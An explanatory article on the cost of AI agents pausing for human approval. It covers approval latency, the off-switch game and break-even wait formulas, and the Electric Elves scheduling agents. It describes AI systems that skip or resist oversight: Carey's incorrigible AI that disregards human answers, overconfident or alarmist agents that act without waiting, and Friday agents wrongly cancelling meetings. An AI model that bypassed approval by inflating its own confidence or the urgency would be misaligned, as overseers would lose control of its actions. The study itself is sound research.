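# The Price of Asking Permission in Time-Sensitive AI Decisions

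## What does it cost an AI to ask permission?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing a file or restarting a server, and other software carries them out. Many agents stop before certain actions and ask a person for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of the controls around such agents, found approval steps in 15 production systems. In its classification, these steps are the only control that halts the agent until a person decides.

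Deference is the general practice of leaving a decision to a person, who may approve, change or refuse the agent's action. It adds the person's judgement, which may rest on facts the agent lacks, but it takes time. A permission request is a message in which the agent proposes an action and holds it until someone answers. If nothing changes during the wait, little is lost. If the situation is changing, the wait has a delay cost, which is the value lost because the decision comes later than it could have.

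### One request from start to finish

Microsoft's *Run modes*, a documentation page for an agent that looks after online services, contains a typical request for permission. The agent finds that high memory use is slowing a web service. It proposes a restart, warns that this may cause 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and shows Approve and Deny buttons. Only the agent's administrators can approve the restart.

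While the user decides, the software is stopped in the middle of a task. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a system for running personal agents that handles this by pausing at the point where the agent tries to use a tool. The system stores the pending action, with its details and the reason for it, and sends the request to the user. The pause can last any length of time. If the user approves, the system runs the stored action; if the user refuses, the agent receives a message saying so and can plan around the refusal.

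Approval latency is the time from the request to the moment the answer takes effect. It has four parts:

approval latency = notice + queueing + review + transmission

Suppose the restart request goes out at 14:00. The administrator is in a meeting and sees it at 14:12 (notice). Another agent's question is already open on the screen and takes until 14:15 (queueing). The administrator reads the memory graph, checks that no colleague is working on the service, and decides at 14:19 (review). The click, an identity check and the restart command take until 14:20 (transmission). The administrator spent only four of the twenty minutes reviewing the request, so a faster reader could save four minutes at most.

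Research on drones has used a similar division. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) split the time an unmanned aircraft waits for its operator into the time before the operator notices it needs attention, the time it queues behind other aircraft, and the time the operator takes to work out the problem and send a command. When they added these waits to a simulation, the predicted number of aircraft one person could control fell by up to 67%. The largest source of delay was operators failing to notice that an aircraft needed attention.

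Office workers also have trouble noticing when an agent has stopped. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents daily. Eleven of them switched to another work task while an agent ran, partly because they could not tell whether the run would last seconds or an hour. One participant said they missed the end of runs "all the time", even while watching for it. The interviews covered waiting in general and did not measure how long permission requests go unseen.

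A queue can form as soon as one person has two agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two coding agents that stop at the same moment. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout and needs to know whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both questions are easy, but one has to wait for the other. Requests from a whole fleet can also queue, as when Waymo's robotaxis stalled in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025.

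Review can be quick when the person is already there. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports human intervention times of 23.9 and 13.8 seconds for people working alongside a web-browsing agent. Those people were already at the screen, so the figures include almost no time for getting their attention and would badly understate the delay for someone in a meeting. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends separately recording the time until the person acknowledges a handover, the time until they have competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime.

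Transmission is usually the shortest part of the delay, though security checks can lengthen it. *Modeling Failure Dynamics in Time-Constrained Authentication Systems* (2026) offers a parallel from the text menus through which people use services on basic mobile phones. It separates the time the user spends reading and typing from the network's round trip and the delivery of a one-time code by text message. While the code is on its way, neither the user nor the system can do anything, but the session's timer keeps running. An approval can also become invalid before the agent uses it. Lecture slides from UT Austin show an approval record that covers one exact action and expires after 15 minutes. If the agent has changed the action since the person saw it, the software rejects the approval and the agent has to ask again.

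All of this is slow for an AI agent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) puts a single agent action at roughly 100 milliseconds to several seconds. At one action every two seconds, an agent could take 600 actions during the twenty-minute wait for the restart.

The average time per case hides the long waits for approval. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) sets out a simple model, without measurements, in which a share *p* of cases finishes automatically in time *L* and the rest also wait a time *W* for a person. The average is then *L* + (1 − *p*)*W*. If 90% of cases finish in ten seconds and the others wait a further twenty minutes, the average is 130 seconds, but each case takes either ten seconds or just over twenty minutes. The slow cases are the ones that someone thought risky enough to need a person.

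### What the delay costs

Some delays are harmful because an opportunity expires. An aircraft may have to reach its target within a set period, and *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* lists missed times on target among the possible results of waiting for a busy operator. The period can be far too short for a person to answer. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (2026) tested agents that operate software through its screen, using tasks where the chance to respond soon disappears. On some dashboard tasks, an agent that needed about 437 milliseconds to react was too late even with no person involved.

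In other cases, a problem gets worse during the delay, as with the web service that is running out of memory. Cummings and Mitchell distinguish sudden aircraft faults, such as the loss of an engine, from gradual ones, such as a navigation system that slowly degrades. In both cases, the aircraft flies below an acceptable standard until the operator attends to it. A worsening fault does more harm every minute and may end in a crash, whereas another hour of delay does no further harm once an offer has lapsed.

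A rival may also act first. Suppose two manufacturers use AI purchasing agents, and both want the last batch of a part from the same supplier. While one agent waits for its manager's approval, the other, which has standing permission, buys the batch. The first manufacturer loses the parts even though the supplier set no deadline and the parts were not deteriorating. Its manager could not have known how long there was to reply, because that depended on when the other firm bought.

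Wang and colleagues model the burden of interrupting the person separately from the delay. Their model applies a penalty for every period in which a task remains unfinished, a one-off penalty for notifying the person, and another for the person's time in answering. If an agent finds the answer itself and withdraws its question before the person takes it up, only the notification penalty remains.

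The delay caused by asking permission and the interruption to the person asked can vary independently. An agent that asks early and works on other parts of the task while it waits may lose no time, but it interrupts the person just as much. An administrator who is already looking at the failing service is barely interrupted, but the fault does just as much harm while the agent waits for an answer. Often the delay affects the service's users, while the interruption affects the administrator.

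Frequent requests can also cause approval fatigue, where a person becomes less attentive as the requests accumulate. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) presents this as one side of a dilemma, in which too many prompts lead users to click "approve" by reflex and too few allow irreversible damage. A rule for when to ask therefore has to weigh the value of an answer against both the delay and the interruption.

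### In, on and out of the loop

The debate about autonomous weapons did much to shape the usual terms for a person's role in AI decisions. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a 2012 definition by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, under which a weapon has a human in the loop if it can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. The group defined weapons with a human on the loop as those with an operator who can override the robot's actions. Out-of-the-loop weapons act without any human input.

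The terms carry over to AI systems in general. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves, so the whole approval latency comes before the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the action. Delivery drones run by the company Wing are an everyday example of having a human on the loop. According to *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), the system assigns orders and flies deliveries by itself, and the pilots in charge can essentially only pause the system so that no more drones leave, or order a landing.

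When a person moves from in the loop to on the loop, the machine no longer waits for approval, but the person has limited time to intervene. The veto window is the time a supervisor has to notice an action, review it and send a veto before the system carries it out. A ten-second window would be useless to the administrator who needed twelve minutes just to see a message. Human Rights Watch made the same point about weapons, and counted some on-the-loop designs as effectively out of the loop because the supervision was so limited. Cummings and Mitchell found that even in a highly automated system where the operator dealt only with exceptions, being slow to notice them cut the predicted number of aircraft per operator by 36%.

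In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) point out that a person "in the loop" may approve a plan, confirm a single transaction or inspect the finished work, and that each role has its own latency and workload. Approving a whole plan requires one wait instead of many, but the person cannot catch a wrong detail in a later step. They add that if an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the person has been notified but has no control. The relevant limit is the reversibility window, the time within which someone can undo an action without escalating harm.

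People can also give permission in advance for a defined class of actions within stated limits, which is called pre-authorisation. Microsoft offers a version of this in an autonomous mode, where the agent restarts the service immediately and reports afterwards. The company recommends this mode for test systems and trusted recurring tasks, but recommends that the agent ask first during incidents on live systems, where delay is likely to cause harm.

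### When nobody answers

Every permission request needs a default for when no answer arrives in time. The system can act, refuse or take some safe interim step. In *What happens when nobody approves the agent*, the developer El Bruno (2026) demonstrates refusal, on the principle that "Silence is not consent." An agent asks to buy ten shares in a simulated trade. The program asks the user for approval up to five times, allowing five seconds for each reply. After 25 seconds without a valid answer, it denies the purchase and any further request the agent makes while working on the same instruction.

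Treating silence as refusal is sensible for a share purchase, because the owner keeps the money and at worst misses a good price. The failing web service is different because its condition changes even if the AI does nothing. Suppose its memory will run out at 14:15, causing a crash that takes the service down for half an hour, and the administrator's approval would not take effect until 14:20. If silence means refusal, users get a thirty-minute outage instead of the minute or less that a restart would have caused. Inaction is the worst option here, and whoever set the default chose it in advance for every occasion when the administrator is away.

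The harm caused by waiting does not by itself justify treating silence as approval. The agent may have misread the cause of the problem, and a restart in the middle of a payment run could lose data. Acting by default also lets bad proposals through most easily when nobody is watching. The agent can avoid some of these risks by taking an interim action, a small, reversible step that slows the loss while it waits for an answer. Here, it might send new visitors to a second copy of the service. The idea is old in robotics. Cummings and Mitchell noted in 2008 that designers can program most vehicles to follow a contingency plan when the operator does not respond, though they expected missions to suffer badly if waits grew unexpectedly.

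### How many systems are in a hurry?

Most agents in commercial use do not seem to need fast responses. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of the 53 deployed systems for which they had an answer, 66% could tolerate response times of minutes or longer. Only 5 of the 20 interviewed cases needed real-time responses, including voice agents that have to keep up with a conversation. The other 15 could run in the background, and some worked in hourly or overnight batches.

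These figures are only indirect evidence about approvals. Pan and colleagues asked for the "maximum allowable end-to-end result latency", which is how long an agent may take to deliver its result, not how long it can wait for a person. The two are related, since a system that delivers its results overnight can probably wait an hour for a signature. But "minutes or longer" also includes systems that could wait three minutes and not twenty. The sample is also skewed towards the researchers' own professional networks, and they advise against treating their numbers as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

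How long people will wait for an agent can differ widely from how long the problem itself can wait. The survey lists an agent that helps engineers sort through service incidents among the uses where a few minutes' delay is acceptable. That agent can only read data and write reports, and engineers make the repairs. They accept the delay because diagnosing the incident by hand would take longer. The survey did not cover how long the broken service can wait for its repair.

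## When is an answer worth the wait?

The agent that plans to restart a failing web service can decide whether to ask first by estimating how much an answer would improve the decision and comparing that with the harm the delay would do. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple mathematical model of what the answer is worth, developed to study why a machine would let a person switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) points out that the model fits any situation where a machine can leave a decision to a person.

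### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot is considering one action and does not know how good or bad the result would be for the human. Call this unknown value *U*. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, which is worth *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means telling the human what it would like to do and waiting. The human then either allows the action, which is worth *U*, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

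The human knows *U*. The robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. Both want the best result for the human.

A rational human allows the action if *U* is positive and blocks it if *U* is negative. Deferring is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)], where E is the average over everything the robot considers possible. A robot that does not ask must choose without knowing *U*. It acts if the average is positive and otherwise switches itself off, so its best choice is worth max(E[*U*], 0), which is never more than the value of deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both good and bad results, even if it is highly confident that the action is good.

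"The Off-Switch Game" compares this result to a theorem about the value of information. In decision theory, the value of a piece of information is the expected worth of the best decision made with it, minus that of the best decision made without it. Free information never has a negative value to a rational decision-maker, who can always ignore it. In the off-switch game, the human's reply tells the robot whether *U* is above or below zero.

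Suppose *U* is the benefit of restarting the web service compared with leaving it alone, and the agent's estimate of *U* is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The units are arbitrary, and the figures in this example are illustrations, not measurements. The restart will probably help, but there is a 31% chance that it will do harm, perhaps by interrupting a payment run. Acting at once is worth 1. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the value of a free, instant and correct answer is

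E[max(*U*, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. The result is 0.691 + 0.704, or about 1.396, so asking gains 0.396. All of the gain comes from the harmful restarts that the administrator would block, which make up 31% of cases and would do 1.28 of harm on average.

If the mean were 2 instead of 1, the chance of harm would fall to 16% and asking would gain only 0.167. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that, in general, the incentive to defer grows with the robot's uncertainty and shrinks as the action's expected value moves away from zero in either direction.

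### Adding a cost for time

In the basic game, an action is worth the same whether the robot takes it immediately or waits for the human to approve it. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, dropped this assumption, pointing out that the person spends time and effort on each proposal while the robot waits. They concluded that the best robot will sometimes act without asking, even when it is unsure of the result.

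The simplest way to add delay is to charge a fixed cost *c* for every minute of waiting. Asking is worthwhile if the gain from the answer exceeds *c* times the wait, so the break-even wait is

break-even wait = (E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)) / *c*

If each minute of slow service causes a loss of 0.05, the agent should wait up to 0.396/0.05 = 7.9 minutes for an answer. With a mean of 2, this limit falls to 3.3 minutes. The twenty-minute approval described earlier would cause a loss of 1.0 from delay and a gain of only 0.396, so asking would leave the service's users worse off on average. But if the administrator had been at the screen with no other request open, the answer would have taken only four minutes of review and one of transmission. The loss from delay would then have been 0.25, and asking would have been worthwhile.

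The loss from delay may not grow steadily. Horvitz and Rutledge (1991), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, modelled delays in emergency medicine with both a straight-line loss and an exponential one, where the value of treatment shrinks by the same proportion in each unit of time. If the restart's value decays exponentially at rate *r*, an answer after *t* minutes is worth 1.396 × e^(−*rt*), which falls to 1 when *t* = 0.333/*r*. At 5% a minute, the break-even wait is 6.7 minutes.

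The same formula applies when a rival may take the prize at any moment. If the rival's chance of acting is *r* per minute, the chance that the prize is still there after *t* minutes is e^(−*rt*). A purchasing agent facing a 5% chance per minute of losing a batch of parts should wait no more than 6.7 minutes, given the same beliefs about *U*. The formula assumes the rival acts at random, but a real competitor may act sooner because it expects the other side to do the same.

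*Time-Critical Action* (Horvitz and Seiver, 1997) describes deadlines as cases where delay does little or no harm up to some point and a great deal after it. Suppose an offer lapses at noon and the agent drops the purchase if it has heard nothing by then. Asking is worth 1.396 multiplied by the chance that the answer takes effect before noon, so it is worthwhile only if that chance is at least 72%. The average approval latency is a poor guide to that chance. An administrator who usually replies in two minutes but spends a third of the day in meetings would fall short of 72% if the offer had only ten minutes to run.

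The agent could instead buy at the last moment if it has heard nothing. In this idealised case, asking is never worse than acting at once, because waiting does no harm before the deadline. But whenever the answer comes too late, the purchase is as risky as if the agent had not asked.

Horvitz and Seiver point out that the harm from a delay depends on what the system does in the meantime, which they call the default state of control. In their medical example, giving fluids to a bleeding patient changes how much harm a delay in surgery does. An interim action such as sending new visitors to a second copy of the web service could similarly reduce *c* and lengthen the break-even wait. The decision at the end of the wait may also be wrong, so they propose a measure of the expected harm from a delay that includes later mistakes.

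All these calculations compare asking once with acting once. An agent that can reconsider every minute must also decide when to stop waiting.

### When the person can be wrong

A person's answer is worth less if it may be mistaken. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has fairly good information about what it should do and the toddler is unlikely to recognise a real fault.

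Suppose the administrator gives the wrong answer about the restart with probability *e*, however much is at stake. Wrong refusals lose some of the 1.396 that good restarts would have contributed, and wrong approvals let through some of the 0.396 of expected harm. Asking is now worth

(1 − *e*) × 1.396 − *e* × 0.396

If the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, the expected value of asking is 1.216 before any loss from waiting. The gain over acting at once falls from 0.396 to 0.216, and the break-even wait falls from 7.9 minutes to 4.3. Above an error rate of about 22%, asking is no better than acting at once, even if the answer is instant. If the action's mean value is 2, that limit drops to 7%, so a reviewer has to be more accurate to improve on the agent's choice when the action looks more promising to the agent.

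Wängberg and colleagues generalised this calculation. They treat any irrational human as someone who makes the better choice with some probability and otherwise makes the worse one. They show that the robot needs only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value when good, its average value when bad, and the chance that the human answers correctly in each of those cases. Unlike Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, they do not have to assume that the robot's beliefs form a bell curve. (Their main theorem as printed weights the losses by the chance that the human is right. The proof uses the chance of error, which is correct.)

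For the restart, the break-even wait depends on which kind of error the administrator makes. It is 5.1 minutes if the administrator blocks every harmful restart but wrongly refuses 10% of the good ones, and 7.1 minutes if the administrator approves every good restart but misses 10% of the harmful ones. Wrong refusals shorten the break-even wait more because most of the proposals are good. An administrator who approves everything never changes the decision, so any delay makes asking worse than not asking. Experiments are needed to measure how often real reviewers catch bad proposals.

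Real mistakes may also depend on the stakes. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) criticise the idea of an irrational person who picks the worse option outright. They instead model a boundedly rational person, who tries to choose well but has limited time or ability to tell the options apart. In one version of their model, the person sees each option's value with some random noise, so most mistakes happen on close calls. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had made a similar assumption.

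Suppose the administrator's reading of *U* for the restart is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The administrator will give the wrong answer about 13% of the time, mostly when the restart would do little good or harm, and the break-even wait is 6.4 minutes. If the same 13% of errors were spread evenly over all restarts, the break-even wait would be 3.2 minutes. The error rate alone is therefore not enough to determine how much a reviewer's answer is worth. Benavoli and colleagues also mention that people may choose at random under time pressure. If so, hurrying the administrator would shorten the delay but also make the answer less valuable.

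They then added a penalty for each message between robot and human. With this change, a robot with no uncertainty about the human's preferences never defers, even if the human is perfectly rational, because it would be penalised for asking a question whose answer it expects to know already. They advise people who want to keep the off switch not to penalise the robot for sending messages. A designer can leave that penalty out of the robot's objective, but cannot do the same with the harm that delay causes when a service is failing, because that harm comes from the service.

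Freedman and Gleave describe a related trade-off in longer tasks. People are more likely to misjudge a long, complicated plan than a single step, so a robot can get more reliable answers by asking about one small action at a time. But longer tasks then require more questions, which increases the total wait. Freedman and Gleave conclude that a household robot that asked permission before picking up a mug or rinsing a plate would be practically useless.

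### When the agent knows more than the person

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied what happens when each side knows something the other does not. In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the deletion code was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely:

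| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person cannot tell which code it has. The person's best response is then to refuse on version 1.0, where approving gives an average result of −1, and approve on version 2.0, where it gives +2. This averages 1 over all four cases. The pair does better if the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code. The person then knows that any request is about the new code, and can approve it on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0. This raises the average to 7/4. So it can be best not to ask even when the person is perfectly rational and the answer is free and instant.

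The result depends on limited communication. Garber and colleagues show that if the assistant could tell the person which code it had, it could safely leave every decision to the person. So in practice, a permission request is worth more if it includes what the agent has found out, though reading that information takes review time.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds an explicit penalty for asking. In its example, a warehouse robot proposes to take an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, which the operator on the floor cannot see. The operator has one of two possible sets of priorities, and the robot does not know which. Under one set, going ahead would mean an average loss of 840. The penalty for asking is 100. If an operator with those priorities would reliably stop the robot, asking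 is worthwhile as long as the chance that she has them is above 100/840, or about 12%, and the robot puts that chance at 50%.

The operator may still give the wrong answer. Before the robot asks, she thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, and a safe retrieval would be worth 430 to her. Her expected value from approving is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she approves. A robot that anticipates this will not give up 100 to ask, and the stack falls. The operator would avoid the accident if she understood that the robot asks only when it has found a problem. Agents that ask about every routine step make this harder to understand, because most of their requests are not warnings. Tong's robot can only proceed or ask, so the failure looks harder to avoid than it is. A real robot could refuse to make the grasp or send a picture of the bracket.

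### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The comparison between acting and asking is older than the off-switch game. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied it to LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something, then chose whether to do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the next step.

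Horvitz calculated the expected value of each option from the probability that the user wanted the service and the value of each possible outcome. These calculations produced two probability thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower one, asked between the two, and acted above the upper one.

A simple example with invented values shows how delay changes the thresholds for asking. Suppose a correct choice to act or do nothing is worth 1, a wrong choice is worth 0, and asking is worth 0.8 whatever the answer. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the service, acting is worth *p* and doing nothing is worth 1 − *p*. The assistant should ask when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8. If a longer wait reduces the value of asking to 0.6, it should ask only when *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6. If the value of asking falls below 0.5, asking is never the best choice. As delay grows, the assistant should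 therefore stop asking about fairly clear cases before it stops asking about the most doubtful ones.

Several of Horvitz's twelve design principles concern the burden of involving the user. Software should resolve important uncertainties through dialogue, consider the user's attention when timing a service, and limit the damage from poor guesses. When it is uncertain, it should do less, but do it correctly. For example, if LookOut could not identify the exact time of a meeting, it showed the relevant week and left the rest to the user. If the user did not answer a question, LookOut apologised and disappeared after a time that depended on the estimated probability that the user wanted help.

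Horvitz also considered urgency. As a user becomes more rushed, failing to provide a service the user wants does more harm, so the program can be less sure that the user wants it before acting. This is reasonable for a program that might open an unwanted calendar window. But the same reasoning would make an agent with access to live systems act on weaker evidence during an emergency, when a mistake may also do more harm.

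### Relying on the agent's own estimates

The main weakness of the break-even rule is that the agent applies it using its own beliefs. It estimates how uncertain it is, how fast the situation is getting worse and how reliable the person is, and an error in any of these can make it ask too little. Suppose that in the restart example the true standard deviation is 2, the true delay cost is 0.05 a minute and the administrator is always right. The agent's beliefs would change the longest wait it accepts as follows:

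| What the agent believes | Longest wait it accepts |
|---|---|
| All the correct figures | 7.9 minutes |
| Standard deviation of 1 (overconfident) | 1.7 minutes |
| Delay cost of 0.20 a minute (alarmist) | 2.0 minutes |
| Both of these errors | 25 seconds |
| The administrator is wrong 20% of the time | 45 seconds |
| Standard deviation of 4 (underconfident) | 22.9 minutes |

If an answer takes five minutes, the correct figures favor asking, but the overconfident agent and the alarmist agent would each act without waiting for it. Because the rule divides the value of the answer by the loss from delay, the two errors multiply, and an agent that made both would not wait even for someone who was already reading the request.

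Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned designers that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. In their simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty increased its incentive to defer but made it less useful. Freedman and Gleave similarly accept a robot that asks only when it is unsure, provided that it is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which each robot learned a person's preferences from 30 noisy choices. Robots that ignored uncertainty and kept only a single best estimate of those preferences never deferred.

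Even a calibrated agent can undervalue an answer if it is wrong about what the person values. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an AI with a 10% chance of having a sign error in its objective. It can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on a fact about the human's preferences that only the human knows. If the error is present, the AI calculates the risky action's value as either 2 or 54. Both are greater than 1, so it chooses the risky action whatever the human recommends. It therefore assigns no value to the human's answer, even though that answer could prevent a loss of 50.

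Carey found that adding a shutdown instruction does not help if the AI decides whether to obey. Hard-coding the AI to obey can improve the human's average result from a loss to 0.9, but this fix fails if the AI finds a way to avoid the situation where the instruction works. Approval steps that other software enforces have a similar advantage over the break-even rule, since they stop the agent however confident it is. But they also stop it when its confidence is justified and the delay is harmful.

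*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) found in simulations that a robot that learns a person's preferences can serve them better than one that follows every order. However, errors in the robot's model easily change both how often it obeys and how much value it produces. Adding extra features that might matter to the person made the robot err towards obedience, while still doing better than blind obedience. The paper recommends designing approximations to err in that direction.

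Another approach is to let the agent learn from the consequences when to ask. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) trained an agent and a simulated human by trial and error, with penalties for safety violations, asking, and overseeing. In a grid with patches of lava, the agent learned to ask near the lava and act alone elsewhere. It reached its goal without a violation, although the human only chose at random among moves that avoided the lava. The agent did not have to state how confident it was, but its judgement depended on the dangers it had met in training. The game also penalizes each interaction without accounting for how long an answer takes.

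Errors about urgency have received less attention in this work than errors about preferences, but Horvitz and Rutledge showed how much they can matter. Their medical program, Protos, decided how long to calculate before recommending a treatment. In one case, it assessed whether a patient had a life-threatening breathing problem that required a dangerous treatment. It stopped after 20 seconds and recommended against the treatment while the probability was still uncertain. When the researchers reduced the assumed harm from delay and left the medical evidence unchanged, it continued for 40 seconds, long enough to prove its recommendation right given its model. The recommendation was the same both times, but the researchers note that a full analysis does not always agree with an early decision.

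For Protos, Rutledge, himself an emergency physician, estimated how much risk each second of delay added, in units of a one-in-a-million chance of death. He also supplied formulas that adjusted this figure for the patient's age, heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 1995) discusses getting similar estimates from experts for monitoring the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems. An operator could decide in advance how much harm a minute of slow service does and which memory readings raise that figure. The agent could still misread the memory graph, but it could not shorten its wait just by judging the situation to be urgent.

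## How long should an AI wait for an answer?

An agent that gets no answer to a request for permission can keep waiting, decide for itself, or do something that makes further waiting less harmful. In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California faced this choice in its own office after giving its members software assistants that made decisions for them when they couldn't be reached. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe what went wrong and the mathematical model they built in response.

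### The Electric Elves

The group named its system the Electric Elves. Each user had an agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user to give a research presentation, order lunch and post the user's location on a web page. It reached the user through a dialog box at a workstation, a handheld computer or a mobile phone.

Friday's most common and most difficult decision was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew the answer, while Friday had to guess from the user's location. But if Friday asked and the user did not reply, colleagues could be left waiting in the meeting room.

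In the first version, Friday learned its rules from examples. It recorded a dozen facts about each situation along with what the user wanted done, and a standard learning program turned these records into a decision tree. A second tree, based on whether users wanted similar decisions made automatically in future, determined when Friday should ask. Whenever it asked, it waited indefinitely. When users did not respond, their colleagues arrived at meetings and wasted their time. The researchers then added a five-minute limit on waiting, after which Friday made the decision itself.

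The time limit helped, but some dramatic failures followed once the system was running around the clock. Pynadath's Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the limit expired and forced it to choose. Tambe's Friday had drawn too broad a rule from a few examples, and when time ran out it applied that rule and volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give. It also wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director. Another Friday postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Scerri and colleagues attribute only the cancelled research meeting and the unwanted presentation to the time limit. They attribute the other two failures to the learned rules, which did not account for the harm of a wrong cancellation or the annoyance of repeated postponements.

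One time limit could not suit every request, because response times varied so much. Users took five minutes on average to answer at a workstation, an hour on a handheld computer, and about two days to decide whether they wanted to give a presentation.

### Calculating the time limit

Scerri and colleagues call their solution a transfer-of-control strategy. This is a planned sequence of steps, each of which either gives someone control of the decision, often for a limited time, or changes the schedule to make more time. They write "ask the human for five minutes, then let the agent decide" as *H*(5)*A*. To compare strategies, they use four ingredients:

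- *Q*ₕ and *Q*ₐ are the expected values of the human's decision and the agent's decision, allowing for the chance and cost of mistakes.
- *p*(*t*) is the probability density of the human's response time, and *P*(*T*) is the chance of an answer by time *T*.
- *W*(*t*) is the loss from leaving the decision unmade until time *t*.
- Buying time, for example by postponing a meeting, has a price and reduces later losses by some amount.

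If the two decision values stay constant, the expected utility of asking and then taking control back at time *T* is

EU(*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ *p*(*t*) [*Q*ₕ − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + [1 − *P*(*T*)] × [*Q*ₐ − *W*(*T*)]

The first part covers every case where the human answers in time. The second covers the cases where no answer comes and the agent decides at time *T*. Differentiating with respect to *T* gives a simple rule. The agent should keep waiting as long as

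(chance per minute of an answer) × (*Q*ₕ − *Q*ₐ) > cost of waiting per minute

where the chance of an answer is the chance given that none has come so far.

Suppose the human's decision is worth 4 more than the agent's, the mean response time is five minutes, and the response is memoryless, meaning the chance of an answer in the next minute is the same however long the agent has already waited. That chance is 0.2 per minute, so waiting brings an expected gain of 0.8 a minute. If each minute of delay loses 0.5, the agent should wait, because the expected loss over the whole delay is 2.5, which is less than 4.

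After twenty minutes without an answer, the delay has cost 10, which the agent cannot recover by acting now. The expected further wait is still five minutes, at an expected cost of 2.5, so the agent should keep waiting. This follows from the first of three lemmas that Scerri and colleagues prove, under which the agent should plan to take back control only if, at some point, the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the advantage of the human's decision. If the cost per minute is constant and the human's response time is memoryless, neither quantity changes. An agent that was right to hand over the decision should therefore leave it with the human indefinitely.

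The answer is different if the loss from delay accelerates, as it may when a room full of people grows impatient. Suppose the loss per minute is 0.1*t*, where *t* is the number of minutes waited. After eight minutes it reaches 0.8, which is what waiting gains per minute, so the agent should take control back. By then, 80% of requests will have had an answer. If the mean response time is an hour, waiting gains only 0.067 per minute, and the agent should take control back after about 40 seconds. The chance of an answer by then is about 1%, so there is hardly any point in asking.

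With these accelerating costs, the three time limits below have the following expected values, measured against deciding at once without asking:

| Time limit | Mean response of 5 minutes | Mean response of 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| The best limit (8 minutes or 40 seconds) | +2.0 | +0.02 |
| Five minutes | +1.9 | −0.9 |
| None | +1.5 | −356 |

Waiting up to five minutes for an answer is nearly ideal when the user is at a workstation, but worse than not asking when the user has a handheld computer. Waiting forever still does some good with a workstation user but is disastrous with a handheld user.

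An overconfident agent that estimates the human's decision is worth only 1 more than its own will take back control after two minutes instead of eight.

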